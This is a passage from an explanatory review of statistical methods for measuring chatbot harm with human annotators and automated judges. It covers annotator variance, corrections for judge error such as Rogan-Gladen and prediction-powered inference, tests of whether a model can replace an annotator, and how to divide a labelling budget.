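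| DICES, accuracy | 20% | 25,000 | not reached at 50,000 |
| DICES, average error | 20% | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 30% | 500 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity, average error | 30% | 500 | 1,000 |

With 30% of the responses altered, tracking the annotators more than doubled the p-value for accuracy on DICES but left it just below 0.05. With 20% altered, tracking them changed the conclusion, because accuracy then showed no significant difference at any budget tested. On the toxicity data, tracking them raised the required budget two- to fivefold, depending on the measure. These ratios are approximate because the researchers tested only nine budgets and none between, for example, 1,000 and 2,500.

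The simulated models may exaggerate the effect. Each one is a panel of annotators redrawn every round, so chance in who is picked affects the models as well as the reference, whereas a real classifier has one fixed standard. The direction of the effect is not in doubt, because when people differ in strictness, treating one person's repeated ratings as independent always overstates how much information they contain.

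Developers can apply the same idea to their own scores by resampling rows (items) and columns (annotators) separately and recalculating the score each time. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) describes this method. Owen and Eckles cite a proof that no bootstrap can be exactly right for such data, but show that resampling both rows and columns tends to overstate the variance slightly when there are many of each. Resampling single ratings as if they were unrelated can greatly understate it. In a set of 100 million Netflix film ratings, this would understate the variance due to differences between films by a factor of about 56,000.

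With three annotators, even the better bootstrap fails. It can form only ten different panels, and one draw in nine picks the same person three times. On average, it understates the annotator term by a third.

### Leaving out one annotator at a time

A simpler check is to remove each annotator in turn and see whether the ranking changes, as Sadab and Sakhawat did for their eight models.

| Annotators | Top model | Rank of Claude 3 Haiku |
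|---|---|---|
| All three | Gemma 3 27B | 3 |
| Without the first | Claude 3 Haiku | 1 |
| Without the second | Gemma 3 27B | 4 |
| Without the third | Mistral Large | 8 |

According to the abstract, the winner changes whichever annotator is removed, but it changes in only two cases out of three. One model still moves between first and last place, which is enough to discredit the ranking.

Leaving out one annotator can show that a ranking is fragile, but a ranking that passes this check may still change with a new panel, because both members of the reduced panel also belong to the full one. If annotators' scores for a model have a standard deviation of 5 points, dropping one of three annotators typically moves the average by 2 points, while replacing all three moves it by about 4.

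A ranking can also be stable overall while its top entries change. For *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged the aesthetic quality of images, some by scoring them and some by choosing between pairs. Leaving out one annotator gave rankings that correlated with the full panel's at 0.95 for scores and 0.98 for pairs, where 1 means the same order. But the top-ten lists overlapped by only 0.71 for scores and 0.86 for pairs. A benchmark that reports only its top entries should check how much they change when an annotator is left out.

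### Drawing smaller panels from a large one

With a larger pool of annotators, researchers can draw many smaller panels at random. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), a machine translation paper, proposes judging an evaluation method by how reliably it gives the same ranking when repeated. It notes that rigorous training and precise guidelines help but may not remove the differences between annotators.

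*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) sampled annotator panels of different sizes from a comparison of speech systems in Indian languages. About 200 annotators were needed to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking of five systems, and about 100 for seven systems. Once there were enough annotators, adding sentences made the ranking only slightly more stable. The 0.95 target is strict for a short list, since swapping two neighbours among five systems lowers the correlation to 0.90.

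*STABLEVAL* (May 2026) explicitly aims for stable rankings. It measures stability as the average Kendall's tau between the ranking from all the annotators and rankings from random subsets of them. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The paper also proposes a scoring method that should be more stable than a majority vote. Like the Dawid-Skene model, the method estimates each annotator's error rates, but it doesn't force each item into one category. A reply with a 60% chance of being correct and a 40% chance of being partly correct gets 0.8 points if partial correctness is worth half a point.

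The table shows how much a system's rank typically varied between subsets, where 0 means never.

| Dataset | Systems | Annotators | Majority vote | STABLEVAL's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 6 | 65 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| ConvAbuse | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS (factual accuracy of summaries) | 2 | 169 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR (medical summaries) | 6 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The perfect stability on ConvAbuse and QAGS is not very informative, because each has only two systems and their scores are far apart. On MT-Bench, the new method was slightly steadier than a majority vote, but the difference may be due to chance because the analysis used only ten repetitions per configuration. On MSLR, with two annotators and 39 summaries, the new method was less steady than a majority vote.

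The paper also argues mathematically that its method becomes perfectly stable as the number of items grows, even with a fixed pool of annotators. The proof assumes that every item has one true quality and that annotators differ only in their errors. If they differ in what they value, as the emoji annotators did, adding items would only measure each panel's own ranking more precisely. The method's error bars for scores are computed by redrawing only the items, so they don't account for the annotators either.

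### Rankings that survive a change of labeller

Some model rankings stay the same even when annotators disagree about individual items. In MultiPref, experts and crowdworkers put six chatbots in the same order. Jha found that MT-Bench's own authors and a group of recruited experts also ranked six models identically, although the two groups named opposite winners in 8.5% of the 246 cases where each was unanimous. For a list of 20 models, though, Jha estimates that changing the annotators would almost always change at least one model's rank.

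*Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?* (Piot, Otero and colleagues, 2025) reports a more surprising result for hate speech. Three small language models labelled posts from HateXplain, a Spanish dataset called DETESTS, and Measuring Hate Speech (MHS). The researchers ranked a series of classifiers using the majority label of three people, and again using each language model's labels. The table gives each language model's agreement with the human majority (Cohen's kappa) and the match between the two rankings (Kendall's tau).

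| Labeller | DETESTS | HateXplain | MHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | 0.31, 0.95 | 0.34, 0.96 | 0.30, 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.05, 0.93 | 0.03, 0.85 | 0.02, 0.79 |
| DeepSeek | 0.04, 0.89 | 0.01, 0.42 | −0.02, −0.75 |

Llama's labels agreed with human labels barely more often than chance, but ranking the classifiers by those labels still gave nearly the right order. Rankings based on any single human annotator matched the majority's ranking almost perfectly (tau of at least 0.995). Piot and colleagues conclude that a carefully chosen language model can help rank classifiers when human labels are scarce, provided someone first checks the ranking on the same dataset.

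However, the researchers simulated the classifiers in this test by randomly flipping a growing share of the human majority's labels. Random flips affect every kind of post equally, so with enough posts, a classifier with more flips will almost certainly score worse against any set of labels that agrees with the majority even slightly more than chance. The same reasoning explains why DeepSeek's labels reversed the ranking on MHS, the only dataset where their agreement with the majority was below chance.

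Real classifiers make different kinds of mistakes, so the choice of labeller can change their ranking. On HateXplain, the language models' majority vote missed 36% of the hateful posts that targeted Jewish people and 11% of those that targeted women. If one classifier missed 100 typical posts of the first kind and an otherwise identical classifier missed 100 of the second, they would score equally on the human labels. On the language models' labels, only about 64 of the first classifier's misses would count as mistakes, compared with about 89 of the second's. The first would therefore rank higher, because the language models also miss more of the posts it misses.

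## Correcting an automated judge with a small set of human labels

When an automated judge labels thousands of responses, people typically label only a few hundred items to check it (the calibration set), and developers report how often the judge agrees with the human labels. Developers can also use these labels to estimate how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, then correct its score and give it a realistic margin of error.

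### Why the raw flagged rate is biased

A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it passes. Suppose people have labelled 50 responses harmful and 50 harmless, and the judge is right on 40 and 47 of them. Its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 94%. The judge then flags 12% of 2,000 new responses. With those error rates, about 162 of the 2,000 must be harmful:

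| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 130 | 32 | 162 |
| Harmless | 110 | 1,728 | 1,838 |
| Total | 240 | 1,760 | 2,000 |

Nearly half of the judge's flags are false alarms. It rarely flags a harmless response, but harmless responses are so common that the false alarms far outnumber the harmful responses it misses.

The bias depends on the true harm rate. This judge would flag 6% of responses from a chatbot that never said anything harmful, and 43% from one that was harmful half the time. The two kinds of error cancel out only when the true rate is 23%. Judging more responses only narrows the interval around the wrong number. The usual 95% interval for the flagged rate, 10.6% to 13.4%, excludes the corrected rate of about 8%.

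### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same problem. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to automated judges. With *p* for the share of responses flagged, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, the corrected rate is

θ = (*p* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

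In the example, this is (0.12 + 0.94 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.94 − 1) = 0.06 / 0.74, or 8.1%. The correction requires a judge that does better than chance, meaning Se + Sp is above 1. If the sum is only slightly above 1, the formula divides by a number close to zero and the result is very unstable.

The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

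where *n* is the number of responses that only the judge labelled, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful items in the calibration set. The three terms in the square brackets come from the choice of responses, the uncertainty about specificity and the uncertainty about sensitivity. In the example they are 0.000053, 0.000953 and 0.000021. The margin of error is 8.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 17%. Lee and colleagues recommend a version with an adjustment for small samples, which gives 0 to 15% here.

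Specificity accounts for 93% of the variance. Three false alarms on 50 harmless items are compatible with a false alarm rate from about 2% to 16%, and that rate applies to more than 90% of the responses. If the judge had made two false alarms in the calibration set instead of three, the corrected rate would be 10.5%. With six, it would be zero. The table shows which extra data would help, assuming the judge's error rates stay the same.

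| Data | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 2,000 judged responses, 50 harmful and 50 harmless calibration items | 8.5 points |
| The same with 20,000 judged responses | 8.3 points |
| The same with 500 harmful calibration items | 8.4 points |
| The same with 500 harmless calibration items | 3.4 points |

Lee and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 simulated datasets for each of 21 true rates, using a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. The ordinary interval around the judge's raw score almost never contained the true rate, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors cancelled out. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. Lee and colleagues also estimated the win rates of six chatbots from human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous chatbots. Correcting GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts removed most of the bias, but the intervals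 were 18 to 27 points wide.

### When a difference is safer than a rate

The uncertainty about specificity mostly disappears from a comparison of two chatbots if the judge has the same error rates on both. Subtracting one corrected rate from the other gives

θ_Y − θ_X = (*p*_Y − *p*_X) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 12% of chatbot X's responses and 18% of chatbot Y's, with 2,000 responses from each. The corrected rates are 8.1% and 16.2%, with intervals of 0 to 17% and 8% to 24%. The intervals overlap, but the difference of 8.1 points has a margin of error of only 3.3 points, because a false alarm rate that is really 4% or 8% would move both corrected rates together. The raw gap of 6 points also has the right sign, but it is too small.

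The comparison fails if the judge's error rates differ between the two chatbots. For example, if Y writes bluntly, the judge might mark 12% of Y's harmless responses as harmful instead of 6%. Y's true rate would then be 8.8%, almost the same as X's. Lee and colleagues found cases on Chatbot Arena where the judge's raw verdicts ranked the chatbots in the wrong order. If the judge had the same error rates for every chatbot, only chance could have changed the order, so its error rates probably did vary. A comparison therefore needs enough calibration items from each chatbot to reveal a large difference in error rates.

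### Prediction-powered inference

A second method, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's average score on the new responses and subtracts the average amount by which the judge's scores exceeded the human labels in the calibration set. It doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity.

Suppose people label 500 responses drawn at random from the same source as the 2,000. They call 8.8% harmful, while the judge flags 12.8%, which is 4 points higher. Subtracting those 4 points from the judge's 12% rate on the 2,000 gives an estimate of 8% for the source. This is lower than the 8.8% that people found because the judge flagged more of the 500, proportionally, than of the 2,000, which suggests that the 500 had a slightly higher share of harmful responses than usual.

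The variance of the corrected estimate is the sum of two terms. The first is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the second is the variance of the difference between the judge's label and the human label, divided by the size of the calibration set. If the judge nearly always agrees with people, the second term is small even with few human labels.

A tuned version uses a weight, λ, to adjust how much the judge affects the estimate. It starts with the human rate in the calibration set and adds λ times the difference between the judge's rate on the new responses and its rate on the calibration set. Setting λ to 0 removes the judge's influence, and setting it to 1 gives the ordinary version. For the judge in the example, the best λ is about 0.42, which gives an estimate of 8.5%.

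Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with a random calibration set and plenty of data, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction. They also show that for yes-or-no labels, no method can improve on the tuned version without further assumptions. Their formulas give these margins for the example, with a true harm rate of 8.1%:

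| Method, with 500 random human labels | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.4 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 3.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.7 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 2.0 points |

Two of the three methods that use the judge do worse than ignoring it. The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, and ignores the direct estimate of how common harm is that a random sample provides. The tuned version does better than ignoring the judge, but the gain is modest, about the same as having 720 human labels instead of 500.

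Lee and colleagues work out when their correction is more precise than human evaluation alone with the same number of human labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and it can label unlimited responses, both must be at least 85% even when half the responses are harmful. Their formula implies that both must reach about 94% when 8% of responses are harmful, and about 99% when 1% are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

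### When the calibration set differs from the test set

Developers often add extra harmful cases to a calibration set because a random sample contains few. This breaks prediction-powered inference. In the original set of 50 harmful and 50 harmless items, the judge flagged 43, seven fewer than people did. The method would correct for this apparent undercount by raising the judge's 12% to 19%, more than twice the Rogan-Gladen estimate. The tuned version would be even less accurate because it starts from the calibration set's 50% harm rate.

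The mix of harmful and harmless items in the calibration set does not affect the Rogan-Gladen correction, because it measures the judge's errors separately on each type. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where half the test items were positive and the positive share of the calibration set varied from 25% to 75%. Their estimate stayed unbiased throughout, while prediction-powered inference was biased whenever the two sets had different shares.

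But the correction assumes that the judge's error rates on harmful and harmless items are the same in the calibration set as in the real responses. A calibration set of blatant insults and simple greetings would make almost any judge look accurate. If the false alarm rate on real responses were 9% instead of 6%, the true harm rate in the example would be about 4%, half the corrected figure. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as long and short responses, which requires more labels. Drawing the calibration set at random from the real responses avoids the problem for both methods, but the set will then include few harmful items.

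### Whether a model can stand in for an annotator

Correction accepts that the judge is imperfect and adjusts the total. Researchers may instead want to know whether a language model could take an annotator's place. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three annotators and typically 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one annotator.
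2. For each item, measure how well the model's label matches the remaining annotators' labels, and how well the left-out annotator's label does.
3. Calculate how often the model matches at least as well as the annotator, and how often the annotator matches at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the model's share is higher than the annotator's share minus a margin, which allows for the model's lower cost. If it is, the model beats that annotator.
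5. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

For example, annotators A and B and the model call a reply harmful, while annotator C calls it safe. When C is left out, the model matches both remaining annotators and C matches neither, so the model wins. When A is left out, the model and A both match B but not C, so they tie.

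A model can pass the test and still be a worse judge than a person. Calderon and colleagues set the margin at 10 points for crowdworkers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts, whose time costs more. Suppose that on 100 items, a model does at least as well as each of three annotators 78% of the time, and each annotator does at least as well as the model 85% of the time. The model would pass if the annotators were experts and fail if they were crowdworkers. The price of an expert's time may justify a wider margin for routine labelling, but it's a poor reason to accept a weaker judge of harm.

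Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed, though sometimes only after seeing examples of human labels. Results also varied within a dataset. When judging emotional support for queer teenagers, all the models passed on sensitivity, but all failed on four of the other nine aspects. Calderon and colleagues warn that a researcher could make a model pass by comparing it with weak annotators, so they ask researchers to publish the agreement among annotators alongside the result.

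The test requires knowing who gave each label, but Omar and colleagues offer a version that doesn't. Their version repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if the data show that disagreement (1 − alpha) rises by less than 10%. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset under the default prompt, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. On an image dataset with known answers, 36 combinations of model and prompt were less accurate than people, and none of them passed. Of the 9 others, 8 passed.

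Harm labels are a harder case. Human alpha on DICES-350 is only 0.20 and the margin is 0.08, so a model could lower agreement by up to two-fifths and still pass. Even so, only four of eleven models passed with their best prompts. When Omar and colleagues tested 13 demographic groups separately, only Gemma-3-12B of those four passed in every group. The other three failed among Latine annotators.

Neither test can detect an error that the model shares with the annotators. A model that passes can also still give a biased flagged rate, because it can match people as well as another person would and still be stricter than they are on average.

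### How closely models match the average safety rating

DICES-350 also has enough annotators to compare a model with average opinion. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) compared OpenAI's models with the share of 112 annotators who called each conversation unsafe. GPT-4's safe-or-unsafe verdicts correlated with that share at 0.59, a higher correlation than 81% of individual annotators had. Its ratings on a five-point scale correlated at 0.61. GPT-4o's verdicts correlated at 0.51, about the same as the median annotator's.

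Beating most individual annotators is easier than it sounds, because one person's verdicts are noisy. If a typical annotator correlates with the average at 0.5, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that the average of three annotators would correlate with it at about 0.7. GPT-4 therefore did somewhat worse than the average of two typical annotators would have, and worse still than the average of three.

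GPT-4's disagreements with annotators also followed a pattern. Of the 27 conversations that GPT-4 rated safe and most annotators rated unsafe, 17 involved the chatbot giving harmless-looking advice on matters such as health or relationships. In 15 of the 21 opposite cases, the chatbot made a biased statement that annotators didn't mind, or failed to condemn one by the user. GPT-4 would therefore rate a chatbot that gives a lot of advice as safer than people would, and this uneven error would distort comparisons between chatbots. GPT-4 also couldn't predict which of two racial groups would find a conversation less safe.

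These models are now old, but newer ones don't clearly do better. In Omar and colleagues' November 2026 tests with default prompting, only one of eleven models, Gemma-3-12B, raised the panel's agreement on DICES-350, from 0.20 to 0.22. Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered it to 0.14.

### When the human target moves

Both correction methods treat the human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues say so, assuming that annotators agree or that some rule has settled their disagreements. The margins of error therefore leave out the variance from annotators, and changing a few human labels can change the corrected rate substantially. Suppose a stricter annotator reviewed the three items labeled harmless that the judge had flagged and decided that two of them were harmful. The judge's specificity would rise to 47 out of 48, its sensitivity would become 42 out of 52, and the corrected harm rate would rise from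 8% to 13%.

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) shows how large such a shift can be. Three annotators scored 242 conversations with customer-service voice agents, as did GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The paper proposes multiplying a judge's score by a correction factor based on the human score. The factors below are for GPT-4.1 on retail conversations.

| Measure | GPT-4.1 | Annotators 1, 2 and 3 | Correction factors |
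|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the customer's goal after a speech-recognition error | 0.44 | 0.20, 0.65, 0.26 | 0.45, 1.48, 0.59 |
| Asking for confirmation when safety requires it | 0.49 | 0.52, 0.44, 0.57 | 1.06, 0.89, 1.17 |

On the first measure, GPT-4.1 is far too generous according to two annotators and too harsh according to the other. The safety gap also changes direction when annotator 2's scores are the target. As Singh and colleagues put it, "the human target itself moves", and rescaling the judge cannot fix that. They used only annotator 1's scores for their main comparisons.

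The gap on telecom conversations doesn't depend on which annotator is used. All three gave the agents between 0.79 and 1.00 for carrying out irreversible actions only after the customer had confirmed them, while the judges' scores were around 0.2. The judges were stricter, because the paper defines a high score as safe behavior, yet the paper describes the annotators as stricter. The evidence is also limited because one annotator's retail scores are identical in all three versions of the experiment. The paper compares only averages, so the annotators may have disagreed more about individual conversations than the table suggests.

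Developers who have kept each annotator's labels can run the correction separately for each annotator to see how much the corrected rate depends on who gave the labels.

### Comparing models without any labels

A small organisation may have no human labels at all. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) consider a Norwegian public agency choosing between chatbots. Their tool, SimpleAudit, uses one language model as an auditor to question the chatbot and another as a judge to grade the conversation from 0 to 100. Instead of comparing the grades with human labels, they propose three checks, which they tried on eight Norwegian scenarios.

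The first check is whether the score separates ordinary models from copies whose tendency to refuse has been removed. With reasonably capable auditors and judges, a randomly chosen ordinary run outscored a randomly chosen altered run at least 89% of the time. The second check is whether the tested chatbot affects the score more than the auditor or the judge does. The chatbot's effect size was 0.52, compared with 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge.

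The third check is whether the score is stable across repeated runs. For ordinary models, one run was typically 8.3 points from the average of ten, and an average of nine of those runs was within 0.9 points of it. The two averages had to be close because they shared nine runs. The 8.3-point figure implies that an average of ten runs is typically almost 3 points from the long-run average.

Gautam and colleagues recommend reporting differences between chatbots instead of absolute scores. Their judges disagreed mainly about how severe a failure was, usually by one step, and much of that disagreement should cancel when the same judge grades both chatbots. But the auditor's influence did not cancel. A very strong auditor made even the ordinary models fail, and the differences between models almost vanished.

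These checks can expose a useless scorer but can't show that a scorer measures harm. A judge that only counted refusals would separate the altered models perfectly, and its scores would be stable and depend mainly on the chatbot. It would also penalise every helpful answer to a harmless question and miss dangerous advice from a chatbot that rarely refuses. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that their contrast tests only refusal, that the checks don't establish what the score means, and that they have yet to compare it with human judgment. They chose their judge by its agreement with GPT-5, which has not been checked against people on this task either. Having several people label 100 of the conversations, including some harmless questions, would quickly expose a judge that only counts refusals.

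## Dividing a labelling budget and reporting the result

A developer with money for 3,000 ratings can collect one for each of 3,000 replies, three for each of 1,000, or 30 for each of 100. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare the choice to reviewing a restaurant. Reviews from 1,000 people who each try one meal give an overall sense of the food, while reviews from 20 people who all try the same 50 meals reveal more about particular dishes. Korn and Welty's simulations mostly favour more ratings per item, while a study of machine translation favours more items. The studies disagree mostly because they measure different things.

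### The case for more ratings per item

Homan and colleagues used the simulator that compares an ideal model with a slightly worse one and fitted it to seven datasets. Six concern offensive, abusive or hateful text, and the seventh contains Amazon reviews. Most have three to six ratings per item. The researchers looked for the smallest number of ratings that would show a significant difference between the two models and the best way to divide those ratings among items.

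One measure Homan and colleagues use is the average distance between a model's mean response and the human mean. On the Stanford toxicity data, this measure needed 500 ratings when the worse model's answers were off by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. It needed 2,000 when they were off by up to 0.1, and 10,000 when they were off by up to 0.05. Across the seven datasets, the requirement at 0.1 ranged from 2,000 to 100,000 ratings, and on six of them the best choice was 100 ratings per item. With 1,000 items, at least 25 ratings per item were necessary. Homan and colleagues conclude that 5 to 10 ratings per item are often too few.

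More ratings per item help here because the measure depends on knowing each item's average. If people's ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of five ratings is typically off by 0.09, and the average of 100 by 0.02. A model error of 0.05 is therefore hard to detect with five ratings but easy with 100.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) extended the method to categorical labels in *Forest vs Tree*, using five labelled datasets. They found that 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure for every dataset, nearly always with more than ten ratings per item (K). The table gives the smallest sufficient budget for two measures, with the best K for that budget. Accuracy compares majority votes, and total variation adds up the differences between the model's and the humans' label distributions.

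| Labels | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500 (K = 1) | 1,000 (K = 120) |
| Safety of conversations, DICES-350 | 1,000 (K = 1) | 500 (K = 80) |
| Offensiveness, D3code | 2,500 (K = 2) | 1,000 (K = 140) |
| Job tweets, first question | 250 (K = 1) | 250 (K = 40) |
| Job tweets, third question | 500 (K = 100) | 250 (K = 240) |

A thousand ratings at 120 per item cover only eight comments, and 250 ratings at 240 per item cover a single tweet. Samples this small are enough in the simulation because the worse model is a little worse on every item. For the job tweets, the fitted distribution also makes opinion divide in almost the same way on every item. A real chatbot, however, might fail only on questions about medicines. If those made up 10% of its conversations, a random sample of eight conversations would contain none of them 43% of the time.

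The figure of 1,000 ratings also applies to a large difference between the models, since the worse one draws 30% of its answers from random noise. Smaller differences need more ratings, as the toxicity figures from Homan and colleagues show.

Both studies have two further weaknesses. First, each simulated model gives K responses per item, just as the annotators do, so raising K averages out noise in the models as well as in the human labels. A classifier that gives the same answer every time it sees an item has no such noise. Second, no dataset had enough ratings per item to show how opinion is distributed within one item, so Homan and colleagues had to assume the shape of that distribution. The same four researchers wrote both papers, and *Forest vs Tree* reports that their lab could not afford to test the results on newly collected labels.

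### The case for more items

The translation study, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, used only real ratings. It covered 15 systems translating English into German and 13 translating English into Chinese. Professional translators marked the errors in translations of 181 documents, and a formula turned the errors into scores. Three translators, from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese, rated each document.

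The researchers simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, then measured how often a second study reproduced the order of every pair of systems that the first had found significantly different. Rating a set of documents once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

When one translator rated every system's version of a document, a strict translator lowered every system's score, so the German rankings were about twice as stable as when the assignment was unrestricted. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) likewise recommends testing models on the same items.

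The translation study never tried more than two ratings per document, and it warns that its advice may not hold for non-expert annotators. Every simulated study used the same six or seven translators, so the results can't show whether a new team would produce the same ranking.

For a fixed labelling budget, collecting one rating per item gives the most precise estimate of an average, provided that the number of annotators, R, stays the same. This follows from the variance formula. The budget fixes the total number of ratings, N × K, where N is the number of items and K is the number of ratings per item, so the term for remaining error is constant. The term for annotators depends only on R, and the term for items shrinks as N grows.

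The same holds when developers compare two classifiers by how often they match the human label. Suppose that on every reply, 80% of people share the majority view. One classifier matches the majority on 90% of replies, the other on 85%, and the two disagree on 10%. With 3,000 replies rated once each, the measured gap is 3.0 points, with a margin of error of 1.1 points from the choice of replies. With 1,000 replies rated three times each, the measured gap is 4.0 points, which is closer to the true gap of 5 points, but the margin is 1.9 points. The difference is easier to detect with single ratings, but they understate how good each classifier is. The better one would appear to be right on only 74% of replies, instead of 90%.

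A second rating also gives developers less information than the first. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) used two annotators' labels for the emotion in a line of dialogue to predict a third annotator's label. On three datasets, the first label improved the prediction 2.6 to 3.1 times as much as the second did.

### Why the studies reach different answers

The translation study treats each system as having one true average quality, and each rating as a noisy measurement of that average. In the simulations, the truth for each item is a distribution of opinion, which a single rating can't reveal. Where the simulations use the majority vote instead, they mostly agree with the translation study. In *Forest vs Tree*, accuracy needed only one or two ratings per item on four of the five sets of labels.

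Even two measures that use the whole distribution can need different numbers of ratings. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained language models on random subsets of the labels that 100 people had given each item. About ten labels per item gave 87% to 95% of the possible improvement in matching the distribution of opinion, but learning which items divide people took 20 to 50. Kohli studied training data, so the exact numbers may differ for test data, but a developer building a benchmark of contested replies has the same reason to collect more than ten labels per item.

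The studies also model annotators differently. Homan and colleagues and *Forest vs Tree* treat every rating as coming from a new person. When Pandita and colleagues followed real annotators across items in their bootstrap study, the best K for average error on DICES rose from 40 to 100. In that crossed design, each extra rating per item also adds a person to the pool, so the increase may reflect a need for more people (R) rather than more ratings per item.

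A small trial on the developer's own task is a better guide to K than any of these tables. For accuracy on DICES with 30% noise, *Forest vs Tree* found that one rating per item was best, while the bootstrap study found that 40 were best, even in the version that did not follow annotators.

### From a claim to N, K and R

A developer can plan the labelling in five steps:

1. Write down the claim, including whose judgment it concerns.
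2. Choose the measure that tests this claim.
3. Run a pilot in which many annotators judge the same few items.
4. Estimate the variance between items, the variance between annotators and the remaining error.
5. Use these variances to predict the margin of error of several designs, then choose N, K and R.

The first step is to decide whether to treat the annotators as fixed or as a sample. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) makes this distinction for panels of automated judges and asks authors to state which claim they are making. The same distinction and reporting advice apply to human annotators.

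The last two steps come from the study of educational and psychological tests. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies them to automated judges, where extra ratings require only computing time. With human annotators, the developer has to settle the design before paying for most of the labels.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* gives an example using human ratings of language learners' responses. The variance was 0.871 between responses, 0.145 between annotators and 0.391 for the remaining error. One annotator's ratings would therefore rank the responses with a reliability of 0.69, and the average of three annotators' ratings would have a reliability of 0.87. If differences in annotators' strictness also count as error, the reliability of one annotator's ratings falls to 0.62.

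A pilot needs more annotators than developers might expect. In *What Do Digital Traces Predict?* (2026), a study of students' online reasoning, six annotators scored the work, but four of them gave 88% of the ratings. The variance between annotators was the least precise of the study's estimates. Chew and colleagues expect more annotators, crossed designs and repeated judgments to make such estimates more stable.

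Suppose 20 annotators each judge the same 30 chatbot replies, for 600 ratings in total. On average, they call 20% of the replies harmful, and the variances are 0.04 between replies, 0.01 between annotators and 0.11 for the remaining error. The estimated standard deviation of annotators' harm rates is therefore 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 6.5 to 16 points.

The developer can now compare ways to use 3,000 more ratings. The fourth column of the table gives the margin of error for the chatbot's harm rate. The last column gives the margin of error for the share of people who object to a single reply, assuming opinion about that reply is evenly divided.

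| Replies (N) | Ratings per reply (K) | Annotators (R) | Margin for the harm rate | Margin for one divided reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 3 | 11.4 points | no useful estimate |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3 | 11.4 points | over 50 points |
| 3,000 | 1 | 100 | 2.4 points | no useful estimate |
| 1,000 | 3 | 100 | 2.6 points | over 50 points |
| 100 | 30 | 100 | 4.5 points | 18 points |
| 30 | 100 | 100 | 7.5 points | 10 points |

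If the claim is that people would call about 20% of the chatbot's replies harmful, the number of annotators matters most. With three annotators, how the developer divides the ratings makes almost no difference. With 100, single ratings of 3,000 replies give the smallest margin, but they can't be used to measure agreement between annotators. Three ratings for each of 1,000 replies are the better choice because they allow that measurement and add only 0.2 points to the margin. Going from 100 annotators to 300 would reduce the 2.4-point margin to 1.8, which may not justify the cost of training another 200 people.

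To claim that one chatbot is safer than another, the developer should use the same prompts for both and have each annotator judge both replies to a prompt. The 3,000 ratings would then cover 500 prompts, with two replies each and three ratings per reply.

A different claim is that a model can predict what share of people would object to each reply. Testing it requires good estimates for individual replies, so with a budget of 3,000 ratings, collecting 30 for each of 100 replies is a reasonable compromise. Thirty ratings are enough to distinguish a reply that a third of people object to from one that two-thirds object to. Collecting 100 ratings per reply would make the estimates more precise, but the budget would cover only 30 replies, which would miss many kinds of harm. Even with the best split, 3,000 ratings might be enough to detect only large differences between models. In simulations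 by Homan and colleagues, that budget was enough on five of the seven datasets when the worse model was off by up to 0.2, but on only one when it was off by up to 0.1.

These calculations assume that replies cost nothing to produce. If preparing an item costs as much as *c* ratings, the most precise average for the money comes from setting K to about

√(*c* × remaining error variance / item variance)

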